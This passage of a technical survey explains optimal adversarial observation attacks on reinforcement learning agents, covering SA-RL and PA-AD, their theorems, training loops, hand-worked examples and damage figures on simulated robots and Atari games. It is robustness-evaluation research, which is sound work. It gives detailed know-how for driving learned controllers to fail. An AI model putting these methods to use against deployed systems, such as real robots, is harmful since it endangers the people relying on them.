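Repeating the operation always converges to the same values, whatever the initial guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed $\hat{s}$, both calculations use the same rewards and probabilities, so the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over $\hat{s}$ cannot increase that difference. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $\gamma$, and convergence follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem. Reducing the error to less than 1 per cent of its initial size takes at most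 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### A corridor and a gridworld

A corridor has three cells in a row. Entering cell 3, the goal, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The victim moves right when it observes cell 1 or 2, and left when it observes cell 3. Without an attack, the rule for cell 3 does no harm, because the victim never acts in that cell. Cell 2 is then worth 1, because the victim reaches the goal from it in one step, and cell 1 is worth 0.9, because it is one step further away.

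The adversary may report either the true cell or an adjacent one. In cell 1 it can't do any damage directly, since the victim moves right whether it observes 1 or 2. In cell 2 it can report cell 3, which sends the victim back to cell 1. The Bellman equations are

$$V(1) = 0.9\,V(2), \qquad V(2) = \min\{1,\; 0.9\,V(1)\}$$

Starting from the values without an attack, and updating both cells at once, the iteration runs as follows:

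| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.656 |
| 44 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Both values go to 0. The victim walks back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, and each round trip delays the reward by two more steps.

MinQ would also report cell 3 here, so on this task a one-step attack happens to find the optimal adversary. It would still underestimate the damage, because its Q-value for moving left from cell 2 is 0.81, the value of a single detour followed by an undisturbed walk to the goal, and the attack repeats the detour every time.

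Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper demonstrates the same thing on a larger grid with traps. The agent earns 1 at the target, which ends the game, and loses 1 whenever it runs into a trap. They computed its policy exactly, using a table instead of a neural network. Without an attack, the agent walks straight to the target. The adversary can drive it into a trap again and again by shifting the reported position one cell up, down, left or right. The paper gives the resulting reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 at every step adds up to only −10.

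Zhang and colleagues use this example to separate two weaknesses. A neural network may extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, as image classifiers do. A policy may also be fragile even with perfect features, because it relies on the agent's exact position being known. The gridworld agent has only the second weakness. An agent that remembers earlier observations can do much better on the grid. A controller with eight memory states came close to a perfect reward against this adversary, but the adversary was fixed, and a new one trained against the controller might find other weaknesses.

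### The algorithm

The exact iteration tries every permitted observation in every state, which is feasible for a handful of cells. Dividing each of the walker's 17 readings into only ten levels would already produce $10^{17}$ states. SA-RL therefore replaces the table of values with neural networks and the iteration with PPO, although any other deep reinforcement learning algorithm could take its place, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *ATLA robust RL*, their public code. One cycle of training looks like this:

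1. Feed the true state $s$ into the adversary's network and sample a perturbation vector $\Delta$ from the distribution it outputs.
2. Add $\Delta$ to $s$ and project the result into $B(s)$. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate of $\Delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Give the perturbed observation $\hat{s}$ to the victim, which samples an action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$.
4. Apply the action in the simulator, and note the victim's reward $r$ and the next true state $s'$.
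5. Store the record $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$ and continue from $s'$.
6. When the batch is full, update the adversary's network with PPO, discard the records and start again.

Clipping makes the penalty $C$ unnecessary, because no observation outside the box reaches the victim. With a budget of 0.05, a proposed change of 0.08 in a knee reading becomes 0.05, and a change of −0.02 stays the same. The network outputs a change rather than a complete observation because $B(s)$ is usually a small region around $s$. If it output the observation directly, it would first have to learn to reproduce its own input to within 0.05.

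A deterministic adversary would be enough in theory, but PPO has to try different perturbations to compare them, so the algorithm samples them. PPO then makes a perturbation more probable if the return that followed was higher than the adversary's value network had predicted. Because this return includes later rewards, a false reading that does the walker no harm at first can become more frequent if it tends to bring the body into a posture where the next false reading makes it fall. The adversary has learned none of this at the start of training, when SA-RL works much like the random attack, as Sun and colleagues point out.

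The adversary uses two small networks, one for its policy and one for its value estimates. Each has two hidden layers of 64 units, the same as the victim's. On the walker, the policy network has 17 inputs, 17 outputs, and about 6,400 weights and biases. Training still takes a long time. Sun and colleagues ran SA-RL for 2 million steps on the walker and 5 million on Ant. The result also depends on PPO's settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained many adversaries per victim and kept the strongest.

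Some of their victims contain an LSTM, a network layer that carries information over from earlier steps. Lemma 1 does not strictly cover these victims, because it assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current observation. An LSTM victim's action also depends on earlier observations, so the current true state is not enough to determine how it will respond. For these victims, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary an LSTM layer too, with 64 units.

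### What the attacker has to observe

The stored records contain the true state, the perturbation, the reward and the next true state, but not the victim's weights, gradients or even its actions. This makes SA-RL a black-box attack. However, the attacker has to run the victim for millions of steps under trial perturbations and see the true state and the reward at every step. Without a simulator, the attacker would have to make a real robot stumble thousands of times without anyone stepping in.

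More recent work tries to reduce what the attacker needs. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) starts with only recordings of the task performed safely, which need not come from the victim. It searches for perturbations using its own models, so it needs neither the victim's rewards nor any trial runs, although it does read the current observation at each step. The paper applies its perturbation budgets to raw sensor values, not normalised ones.

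### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues use the quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the exact solution of the adversary's MDP. Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every exact solution to its objective is an optimal adversary. SA-RL meets this definition, while MinBest, MaxWorst, MinQ and MaxDiff do not. Meeting the definition does not guarantee that training will find a solution.

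SA-RL may not find the strongest attack, even on a tiny problem. Sun and colleagues tested it on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the state consists of two numbers, and the lowest possible reward is −200. SA-RL reduced the victim's reward to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps. Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's failure to sparse rewards. The car loses 1 per step until it reaches the top, so most perturbations give the adversary the same immediate reward, and it has little to learn from until an episode ends early or late.

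The 2021 paper describes the reward under an optimal adversary as an absolute lower bound on what the agent can receive. This is correct for the exact optimal adversary, but an evaluator never has that adversary for a walker or an Atari game. The reward under a learned adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case reward, as it is with one-step attacks. SA-RL's bound is usually much tighter than theirs on MuJoCo tasks, where it made two of the four undefended victims move backwards and earn negative rewards.

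### The difficulty with images

In the adversary's MDP, an action has as many coordinates as a state, which is 17 on the walker and 28,224 on an Atari game. Even if the adversary could only raise or lower each coordinate by the full budget, it would have $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ options on the walker. On Atari, the number of options has about 8,500 digits.

PPO and similar algorithms learn from differences in reward without having to try every option, but random changes to an image produce hardly any such differences. The victim will usually make the same joystick move whatever the untrained adversary does, so the rewards contain almost no information about which pixels matter. FGSM gets this information from a single gradient, which SA-RL does not use.

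The network also grows. In the Atari networks of Sun and colleagues, the final hidden layer has 512 units. Connecting that layer to 18 joystick moves takes 9,216 weights, while connecting it to 28,224 pixel changes takes about 14.5 million. In their experiments, SA-RL did not converge to a good attack on any of the Atari games within 5 to 10 million frames of training.

Theoretical results on efficiency don't remove this obstacle. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the merged problem a meta-MDP and shows that an attacker can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time, or learn one from a polynomial number of samples. If these bounds depend on the number of states, as such bounds normally do for problems with finitely many states, they don't help in practice when every possible image is a state.

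### An earlier version with extracted features

In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), Russo and Proutiere had already set up the same MDP and trained adversaries to solve it, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no existing attack followed a theoretical framework of this kind. Russo and Proutiere presented the work at the American Control Conference in 2021. Their version is more general in that the adversary's reward need not be the negative of the victim's. An attacker could reward the adversary for steering a system into particular states, or for making its output oscillate. They also use "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows the dynamics and rewards as well as the policy and can therefore compute the attack without trial and error.

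In a 6-by-6 gridworld, the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners, and the adversary may misreport the agent's position by one cell. Under the optimal attack, computed exactly, the agent never reached a corner from most cells, though it still did from a few cells near the corners. An attack modelled on MinBest was clearly weaker, and from many cells it only delayed the agent. An attack modelled on the worst-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues matched the optimal attack from almost every cell, but from one cell it let the agent finish in five steps.

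For larger tasks, Russo and Proutiere trained the adversary with DDPG. They ruled out DQN, which needs a separate output for every possible action, and also methods with randomised policies, on the grounds that the adversary's action space was too large for a probability distribution. SA-RL's results with PPO suggest that the second objection was too pessimistic for observations with tens of coordinates. Russo and Proutiere also found a shortcut for deterministic victims:

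$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\hat{s}) = -\,Q_{\nu}(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$$

The left side is the value to the adversary of presenting $\hat{s}$, and the right side is the victim's Q-value under continued attack, $Q_{\nu}$, which MinQ lacks. A false observation affects the outcome only through the action it causes, so the critic can take the victim's action as input instead of the whole perturbed observation. With images, this makes the critic's input much smaller, but the attacker then has to see the victim's actions, which SA-RL does not require.

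In the 2019 experiments, the learned attack did more damage than the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues on all four small control tasks. On MountainCar with a budget of 0.05, it reduced a DQN victim's discounted reward by 49.9 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the gradient attack.

In Pong, the only task with images, Russo and Proutiere avoided the large action space by reducing each image to the ball's two coordinates and the positions of the two bats. The adversary could change one of these four numbers by one pixel, which left eight possible perturbations, few enough for a DQN. After 500 episodes of training, the victim's score had dropped from the maximum to near the minimum.

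Sun and colleagues object that this solution requires someone to know which features matter and how to extract them, which is hard in many applications. Russo and Proutiere consider it very likely that a determined attacker would do this work. The solution also limits evaluation, because the adversary can only move objects and can't exploit faint pixel patterns that mislead the network. The budgets also measure different things. Russo and Proutiere put the size of their change at 0.013 in the full image, but this cannot be an l-infinity budget, because moving a bat by one pixel changes a few pixels by the whole difference between bat and background, which is far more than 0.013.

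Russo and Proutiere also combined learning with gradients, for an attacker who has access to the victim's network. During training, they sometimes mixed the adversary's random exploration with a gradient step that made the victim's least probable action more likely. On MountainCar, the victim averaged −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under the gradient attack, −163.2 under the learned attack with ordinary exploration, and −173.6 under the learned attack with gradient-guided exploration. They caution that the improvement depends strongly on the choice of parameters. The gradients only guided exploration during training, and the adversary's network still had to output the complete perturbation.

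## Splitting the attack between a director and an actor: PA-AD

In PA-AD, a learned network chooses how the victim's action, or its action probabilities, should change, and a gradient computation then finds the perturbation. The network's choice is much smaller than choosing the perturbation itself. Sun and colleagues call the network the director and the gradient computation the actor. This actor is an optimisation step that involves no learning, and it is unrelated to the actor in actor-critic algorithms such as A2C.

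The split relies on the same fact as Russo and Proutiere's shortcut, which is that a false observation affects the game only through the victim's response to it. If two perturbed Atari images lead the victim to choose each joystick move with the same probability, the game continues in the same way under both, apart from chance. An attacker can therefore first decide which probabilities it wants and then look for an image that produces them.

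### Attacks as changes of policy

Under an adversary $\nu$, the victim behaves in the true state $s$ like an unattacked agent with the policy

$$\pi_{\nu}(\cdot|s) = \pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$$

Sun and colleagues call the change from $\pi$ to $\pi_{\nu}$ a policy perturbation. On an Atari game, $\pi_{\nu}(\cdot|s)$ consists of at most 18 probabilities, while $\nu(s)$ consists of 28,224 pixel values. Policy perturbations are also easier to analyse, because the damage from a given change in the action probabilities depends only on the environment, while for a change in the pixels it depends on the victim's network as well. A director could guide an attack that alters the victim's actions directly, since that is a policy perturbation too.

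The budget limits which policies the attacker can produce. The reachable set contains every policy that some permitted adversary induces:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(\pi) = \{\pi_{\nu} : \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every } s\}$$

The adversary chooses an observation for each state separately, so each state has its own region of reachable action distributions, and the set contains every combination of choices from these regions. In the earlier two-step task the regions are intervals, and the probability of $a_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 in $s_1$ and from 0.3 to 1 in $s_2$. With three actions, all possible distributions form a triangle, and the reachable region is a patch of it that contains the victim's own distribution. A neural network is a continuous function, so the patch is in one piece and includes its edge, but it can have an irregular shape. Computing the patch for an Atari agent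 would mean working through all permitted images, which PA-AD avoids.

### The outermost boundary and Theorem 4

Draw a ray from the victim's own distribution $\pi(\cdot|s)$ through another reachable distribution. If the patch has a dent, the ray may leave it and enter it again, but there is always a last reachable point. A policy $\pi'$ lies on the outermost boundary if it uses such a last point in every state. Formally, there must be no state $s$ and no $\theta > 0$ for which the reachable set contains a policy with the distribution

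$$\pi'(\cdot|s) + \theta\big(\pi'(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

in state $s$. Theorem 4 of the PA-AD paper states that the outermost boundary always contains an optimal policy perturbation. The attacker can therefore ignore shifts of partial strength and only has to find the right direction in each state.

The theorem holds because the victim's value can only rise, only fall or stay constant along a line of action distributions. To see why, take one state $s$ and keep the victim's behaviour in all other states fixed. Let its distribution in $s$ be the mixture $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 + \alpha\mu_1$, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1. After leaving $s$, the agent earns some reward until it comes back to $s$, if it ever does, and from then on it expects $V(s)$ again, discounted for the time that has passed. Hence

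$$V(s) = A(\alpha) + B(\alpha)\,V(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(s) = \frac{A(\alpha)}{1-B(\alpha)}$$

Here $A$ is the expected reward before the return to $s$, and $B$ is the expected discount at the return, which is never more than $\gamma$. Both are linear in $\alpha$, because mixing two distributions mixes their consequences in the same proportions. The derivative of a ratio of two linear functions never changes sign:

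$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\frac{a_0 + a_1\alpha}{b_0 + b_1\alpha} = \frac{a_1 b_0 - a_0 b_1}{(b_0 + b_1\alpha)^2}$$

The value of any other state is a constant plus a non-negative multiple of $V(s)$, so it moves in the same direction as $V(s)$ or not at all. Sun and colleagues take this result from a 2019 paper by Dadashi and colleagues on the geometry of value functions.

The corridor from the discussion of SA-RL shows how uneven the change can be. Suppose the victim moves right from cell 2, into the goal, with probability $q$, and otherwise goes back to cell 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of cell 2 is

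$$V(2) = \frac{q}{0.19 + 0.81q}$$

This gives 1 at $q = 1$, 0.84 at $q = 0.5$, 0.37 at $q = 0.1$ and 0 at $q = 0$. An attacker who stopped at $q = 0.5$ would do only 16 per cent of the possible damage, while lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0 does 37 per cent of it.

To prove Theorem 4, we start with any optimal attack and suppose that in some state $s$ it stops short of the last reachable point. We then compare three policies that differ only in $s$, where they use the victim's own distribution, the attack's distribution, and the last reachable point. The attack's distribution lies on the straight line between the other two. Because the attack is optimal, moving from the victim's distribution to the attack's cannot raise the value. Continuing to the last reachable point therefore cannot raise it either, so the attacker can use that point instead. Repeating this replacement state by state gives an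 optimal attack on the outermost boundary.

All the policies in this comparison must keep the attack running in the other states. The published proof instead uses the plain victim policy $\pi$ for one of these policies, and *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2023) repeats this. Read literally, the proof compares policies that may differ in many states at once, in which case the rule about straight lines does not apply. The version above corrects this without changing the theorem.

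The formal definition also leaves out states where the victim's own distribution is already the worst reachable one. The attacker should leave such a state alone, but a shift of zero has no direction, so it is not part of the outermost boundary. This omission is harmless in practice because the director can request an unreachable direction, and the observation then has no effect on the victim. The opposite of any direction that helps the victim must be unreachable in such a state, since moving that way would otherwise hurt the victim or make no difference to it.

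Theorem 4 narrows the search but does not identify the right direction. In the two-step task, it leaves four candidates, one for each combination of interval ends, worth 3.2, 4.0, 7.5 and 9.5 to the victim. MaxDiff also makes large shifts but chooses their direction without regard to reward. The right direction depends on what the attacker can do in later states, so Sun and colleagues train the director by reinforcement learning.

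### The director's decision problem

The director faces a decision problem that Sun and colleagues call the Policy Adversary MDP, or PAMDP. It has the same states and discount factor as the original task. If the victim chooses its actions at random from a distribution, the director's possible actions are the vectors

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \Big\{d \in [-1,1]^{|A|} : \sum_i d_i = 0\Big\}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions available to the victim. The entries add up to zero because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. In a game with the moves left, right and fire, $d = (-1, 1, 0)$ is a request to shift probability from left to right. Only the direction matters, so $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$ is the same request.

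The actor $g$ turns the request into a perturbed observation $g(d,s)$. The transition probabilities and rewards are

$$\hat{P}(s'|s,d) = \sum_a \pi(a|g(d,s))\,p(s'|s,a), \qquad \hat{R}(s,d) = -\sum_a \pi(a|g(d,s))\,R(s,a)$$

Like the adversary's MDP in SA-RL, this problem treats the victim as part of the environment, but now the actor belongs to the environment too. If $\rho$ is the director's policy, the complete adversary is $\nu(s) = g(\rho(s), s)$. (The PA-AD paper uses the letter $\nu$ for the director's policy.)

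For a victim with random actions, the actor solves the problem that the paper labels (G):

$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\|$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\big)^{\top} d = \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\|d\|$$

The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths only if they point the same way. The constraint therefore keeps the shift in the requested direction, and the maximisation makes it as large as possible.

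A deterministic victim, such as a DQN that always plays its top-rated move, has no probabilities to shift. The director instead picks a target action $\hat{a}$ from the victim's own list, and the actor solves (G_D):

$$g_D(\hat{a},s) = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat{a}|\hat{s}) - \max_{a \ne \hat{a}} \pi(a|\hat{s})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the victim's action scores, and the victim plays the action with the highest score. It plays the target action if the bracket is positive, and another action if no permitted observation makes the bracket positive. Over many episodes, the director can learn from the resulting rewards which targets are useful in which states.

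With continuous actions, the director's target is a complete set of torques, and the actor brings the victim's output $\pi_D(\hat{s})$ as close to it as possible. The paper labels this problem (G_CD):

$$g_D(\hat{a},s) = \arg\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi_D(\hat{s}) - \hat{a}\|$$

If a PPO victim draws its torques from a normal distribution, the mean of that distribution replaces $\pi_D(\hat{s})$. Sun and colleagues also describe a version that lets the attacker control the spread, by minimising the KL divergence from the victim's distribution to a normal distribution centred on the target with a preset standard deviation.

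The rule about straight lines does not hold for torques, because it concerns mixtures of action distributions and changing an average torque does not mix two policies. A moderate torque at the knee could be worse for the walker than either extreme, so the director must also be able to request targets inside the reachable range. (G_CD) allows this because the actor aims for the target itself rather than pushing as far as possible in its direction. If the actor solved (G_CD) exactly, the director could produce any torque within reach.

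### The algorithm and the size of the search

The training loop is the same as SA-RL's except for how it produces the perturbation. The director's network reads the true state $s$ and samples a direction or a target action. The actor then uses the gradients of the victim's network to compute a perturbed observation $\hat{s}$ inside $B(s)$. After the victim responds to $\hat{s}$, the attacker stores the sampled direction or action, instead of the perturbation, with the states and the reversed reward. It can then update the director with any reinforcement learning algorithm, which doesn't have to learn which pixels lowered the reward. Sun and colleagues trained their directors with PPO on MuJoCo and, for undefended Atari agents, with ACKTR, a relative of A2C that also uses curvature estimates.

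The two attacks' learned networks differ mainly in how many numbers they output at each step:

| Task | SA-RL | PA-AD's director |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 |
| Atari, victim with random actions | 28,224 | At most 18 |
| Atari, deterministic victim | 28,224 | One choice from at most 18 moves |

On Ant, the director outputs eight numbers, one for each joint torque. On Atari, a direction with 18 entries has only 17 that can vary freely, because all 18 must sum to zero. PA-AD reduces the size of the director's output but not its input. The director still receives the complete true state, so on an Atari game it needs a network that can process images.

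*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PA-AD's split as a way to shrink the space that reinforcement learning has to search. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes it as a search for a misleading direction in the action space, followed by a numerical approximation in the state space.

*CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that observe images of 12,288 numbers, uses the name PA-AD, expanded as "Policy-Aware Adversarial Attack", for a different baseline. According to its appendix, this baseline trains a policy that outputs the whole perturbation, with no director and no gradient step. That is essentially SA-RL, so readers can learn little about Sun and colleagues' method from the baseline's results.

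### One actor step by hand

Suppose a victim observes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and its action is the single number $2x - y$. In the true state $(0.1, 0.2)$ its action is 0. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can move $x$ between 0.05 and 0.15 and $y$ between 0.15 and 0.25, which gives actions from −0.15 to 0.15.

Suppose the director requests an action of 1. The actor then minimises the squared distance $(2x - y - 1)^2$, whose gradient at the true state is

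$$2 \times (0 - 1) \times (2, -1) = (-4, 2)$$

FGSM moves each coordinate against the sign of its gradient by the full budget, so $x$ rises to 0.15 and $y$ falls to 0.15. The victim's action becomes $2 \times 0.15 - 0.15 = 0.15$. No permitted observation brings the action closer to the target of 1. FGSM solves the problem exactly here because the victim is linear.

If the director requests 0.05 instead, the gradient is smaller but has the same signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so it produces the same observation and the same action of 0.15. This misses the target by 0.10, while the unperturbed observation would have missed by 0.05. A finer solver could choose $(0.125, 0.2)$, which gives exactly 0.05. PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget changes the action by 0.015 at a time, so it reaches 0.045 after three steps and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.045.

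With a single FGSM step, then, the distance to the target doesn't affect the perturbation. If the victim has several torques, different targets can lead to different corners of the box around the true state. But nearly every coordinate still moves by the full budget, and the director cannot choose a small change. This limitation matters only if the most harmful torque lies inside the reachable range.

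Sun and colleagues used a single FGSM step against undefended agents and mentioned that PGD could improve the attack. *SAJA* (2025), which studies attacks on teams of agents, uses PGD in its version of the attack. A director outputs a worst-case target action, and PGD searches for an observation that makes the agent produce it.

The result also depends on the norm. The attack library *RoAd-RL* (2026) limits perturbations in the l-infinity norm for victims with discrete actions and in the l2 norm (Euclidean length) for those with continuous actions. With an l2 budget of 0.05, the largest action an attacker could produce in the example is about 0.112, down from 0.15.

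*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack that works much like PA-AD's actor without a director. It takes an FGSM-style step that moves the victim's action closer to a target drawn at random from around the original action. These perturbations change the victim's behaviour but are not aimed at lowering its reward. Comparing this attack with PA-AD on the same victim would roughly measure how much the director's training contributes.

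### Theorem 7

Theorem 7 states that for any MDP, any fixed victim and any budget, an optimal director policy in the PAMDP induces an optimal adversary. PA-AD therefore has an optimal formulation in the same sense as SA-RL, even though its director has far fewer options. The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions.

The proof uses an imaginary attacker who sets the victim's action distribution directly and receives a reward of minus infinity for any distribution outside the reachable set. The best policy for this attacker is an optimal policy perturbation, and by Theorem 4, at least one such perturbation lies on the outermost boundary. In every state, the director can request the direction that leads from the victim's own distribution to the one this attacker would choose. Only one reachable distribution is farthest in that direction, so the actor must produce the attacker's choice.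 The best director policy therefore does at least as much damage as the imaginary attacker, and no permitted adversary can do more, so the two do equal damage.

Deterministic victims need a separate argument, because their reachable set consists of isolated policies with no lines between them. The director requests the action that the victim would take under an optimal adversary. Some permitted observation triggers this action, so the maximum in (G_D) is positive and the victim takes the requested action.

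### From the theorem to the program

Theorem 7 assumes an actor that solves its problem exactly and a director that has found the best policy. The actual program guarantees neither.

The constraint in (G) is hard to enforce for a neural network, because the observations that shift the victim in exactly the requested direction can form a complicated, non-convex set. Sun and colleagues replace (G) with an objective that rewards the right direction without insisting on it:

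$$J(\hat{s}; d, s) = \|\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s)\| + \lambda\,\cos\big(\pi(\cdot|\hat{s}) - \pi(\cdot|s),\, d\big)$$

The first term measures the length of the shift. The second is the cosine of the angle between the shift and the request, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the main experiments use $\lambda = 1$.

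With this objective, a long shift in a partly wrong direction can score higher than a short one in the right direction. Suppose the director requests $(-1, 1, 0)$, and the actor can choose between an observation that shifts the probabilities by $(-0.1, 0.1, 0)$ and one that shifts them by $(-0.6, 0, 0.6)$. The small shift has length 0.14 and cosine 1, so its score at $\lambda = 1$ is 1.14. The large shift has length 0.85 and cosine 0.5, so its score is 1.35. The actor therefore picks the large shift, which moves probability to the third action instead of the second. It would pick the small one only if $\lambda$ were above 1.41. Since the director trains with this actor, it can partly adapt by learning which requests lead to low rewards, but Theorem 7 no longer guarantees an optimal attack.

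The FGSM step adds an error of its own. As with MaxDiff, the search cannot start exactly at the true state, here because a shift of zero has no direction. The published pseudocode leaves the starting point open. (Its next line takes the sign of the perturbation $\delta$, where it presumably means the sign of the gradient.)

Sun and colleagues point out that deterministic victims do not need the relaxation, but in practice their actor may use cross-entropy instead of the objective of (G_D), as it does against robustly trained Atari agents. Minimizing cross-entropy raises the target action's probability regardless of how likely the closest rival is. Suppose one observation gives the target a probability of 0.45 and a rival action 0.50, while another gives the target 0.40 and no other action more than 0.35. The first observation is better under cross-entropy, although it makes the victim play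 the rival, while the second is better under (G_D) and makes the victim play the target.

The director's training may also miss the best policy, as SA-RL's may. Sun and colleagues argue that poor exploration in a large problem can weaken an attack much more than the relaxation does, and they cite comparisons of PA-AD with SA-RL as support. Those comparisons reflect each attack's total error, so they are consistent with the argument but do not measure the relaxation's effect separately.

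### Tests of the relaxed objective

In 2021, Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD with seven values of $\lambda$, from 0.2 to 5, on four tasks:

| Task | Natural reward | Attacked reward, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20 to −18 |
| Boxing | 96 | 14 to 21 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 795 to 954 |
| Ant | 5687 | −2597 to −2239 |

The differences are small compared with the drop from the natural reward, and no value was best on every task. An attacker can probably leave $\lambda$ at 1 on tasks like these. The test does not show that the relaxed objective comes close to (G), because all seven versions use the relaxation and could share the same error.

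The small differences may also have a technical cause. When the shift is tiny, a small step can reverse its direction while hardly changing its length. If FGSM starts close to the true state, the cosine term therefore determines the sign of nearly every gradient component, whether $\lambda$ is 0.2 or 5.

The figures for Walker2d and Ant are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the MuJoCo experiments use (G_CD), which contains no $\lambda$. Yet the results listed under $\lambda = 1$ are identical to those of the main experiments, including the standard deviations. It is unclear what $\lambda$ controlled in these runs, so the Pong and Boxing results are more useful evidence.

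Sun and colleagues also compared attacks on a task small enough to check every possible outcome. It has two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8. The victim chooses the three actions in the first state with probabilities 0.215, 0.429 and 0.356. The attacker may alter only this distribution, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2. MinBest, MaxWorst, MaxDiff and PA-AD each arrived at a different distribution on the boundary of the permitted disk, but only PA-AD found the one with the lowest value.

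The effect of each attack can be calculated from the published rewards and transition probabilities, assuming that the lists cover the first state's actions before the second's. Without an attack, the first state is worth 1.56, and the worst permitted distribution lowers this to 1.38. MaxWorst, which raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value as far as possible, lowers it to 1.41. The result for MinBest depends on which action counts as "best". Lowering the probability of the action with the highest Q-value gives 1.40, but lowering that of the victim's most frequent action gives 1.59, which is better for the victim than no attack.

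This check supports Theorem 4 and shows that the direction of a shift matters even when every attack uses the full budget. However, it is a weak test of the relaxed objective. The attacks changed the probabilities directly, without perturbing an observation or following a network gradient. The permitted region was also a disk centred on the victim's distribution, so the attacker could move equally far in every direction. A full-length shift in the requested direction therefore maximises both terms of $J$ at once, so length and direction can't conflict.

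The MountainCar result is better evidence, because PA-AD brought the victim's reward so close to the minimum that no attack could have done noticeably better. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, PA-AD and SA-RL converged to the same attacked reward. SA-RL does not use the relaxation, so the agreement suggests that the relaxation barely weakened the attack on this task. But CartPole has only two actions, so the director can only request more of one or the other. In an Atari game with 18 moves, the actor can deviate from the requested direction in many more ways, and the true worst case is usually unknown.

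## Damage to undefended agents, and the choice between the two attacks

On simulated robots with short observations, SA-RL and PA-AD both do more damage than the one-step attacks. On Atari games, PA-AD often drives the score to its minimum, while SA-RL does barely more damage than random noise. Most of the figures date from 2021 and 2022, and later measurements conflict with them on which attack takes less computing time.

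### Four simulated robots

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on the same four PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues had attacked with SA-RL in 2021, with the same budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. They trained the PA-AD directors with PPO, for 5 million steps on Ant and 2 million on the other tasks. The victims chose their torques deterministically during the tests. Each figure below is an average over 50 episodes, and those for Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD come from the strongest of many adversaries trained with different settings.

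| Task | Natural reward | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

The PA-AD paper's figures for MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL match those that Zhang and colleagues had already published, so Sun and colleagues seem to have reused them. This makes the comparison more convincing in one respect, because SA-RL's inventors tuned it themselves, so PA-AD's lead on three tasks can't come from a careless rerun of SA-RL.

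The negative rewards on HalfCheetah and Ant under SA-RL indicate that the robots move backwards. Both earn reward for forward speed, so a robot that stands still earns little, and one that moves backwards loses reward. Robust Sarsa leaves both victims with less than a tenth of their natural reward. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the robot stops moving under Robust Sarsa and travels in the wrong direction under SA-RL. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its reward of −660 under SA-RL is an average loss of about 0.7 per step, compared with a gain of about 7 without an attack. To keep a robot moving backwards, the adversary has to coordinate false readings over many steps, which one-step attacks do not attempt.

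On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns a bonus for every step before that. An attacker therefore does best by making the robot fall early, and the total reward seldom drops below zero. On Hopper, PA-AD reduces the reward to 160, about 5 per cent of its natural value, while SA-RL reduces it to 20 per cent.

SA-RL is the stronger attack on HalfCheetah, by 304 points. This difference is nearly six times its standard error, which is about 53 according to the published standard deviations, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it. PA-AD's lead of 282 points on Walker2d is also well beyond what such variation would be likely to produce. But these standard errors only cover variation between episodes. Each task had only one victim, and a second HalfCheetah agent trained in the same way might have produced the opposite ranking.

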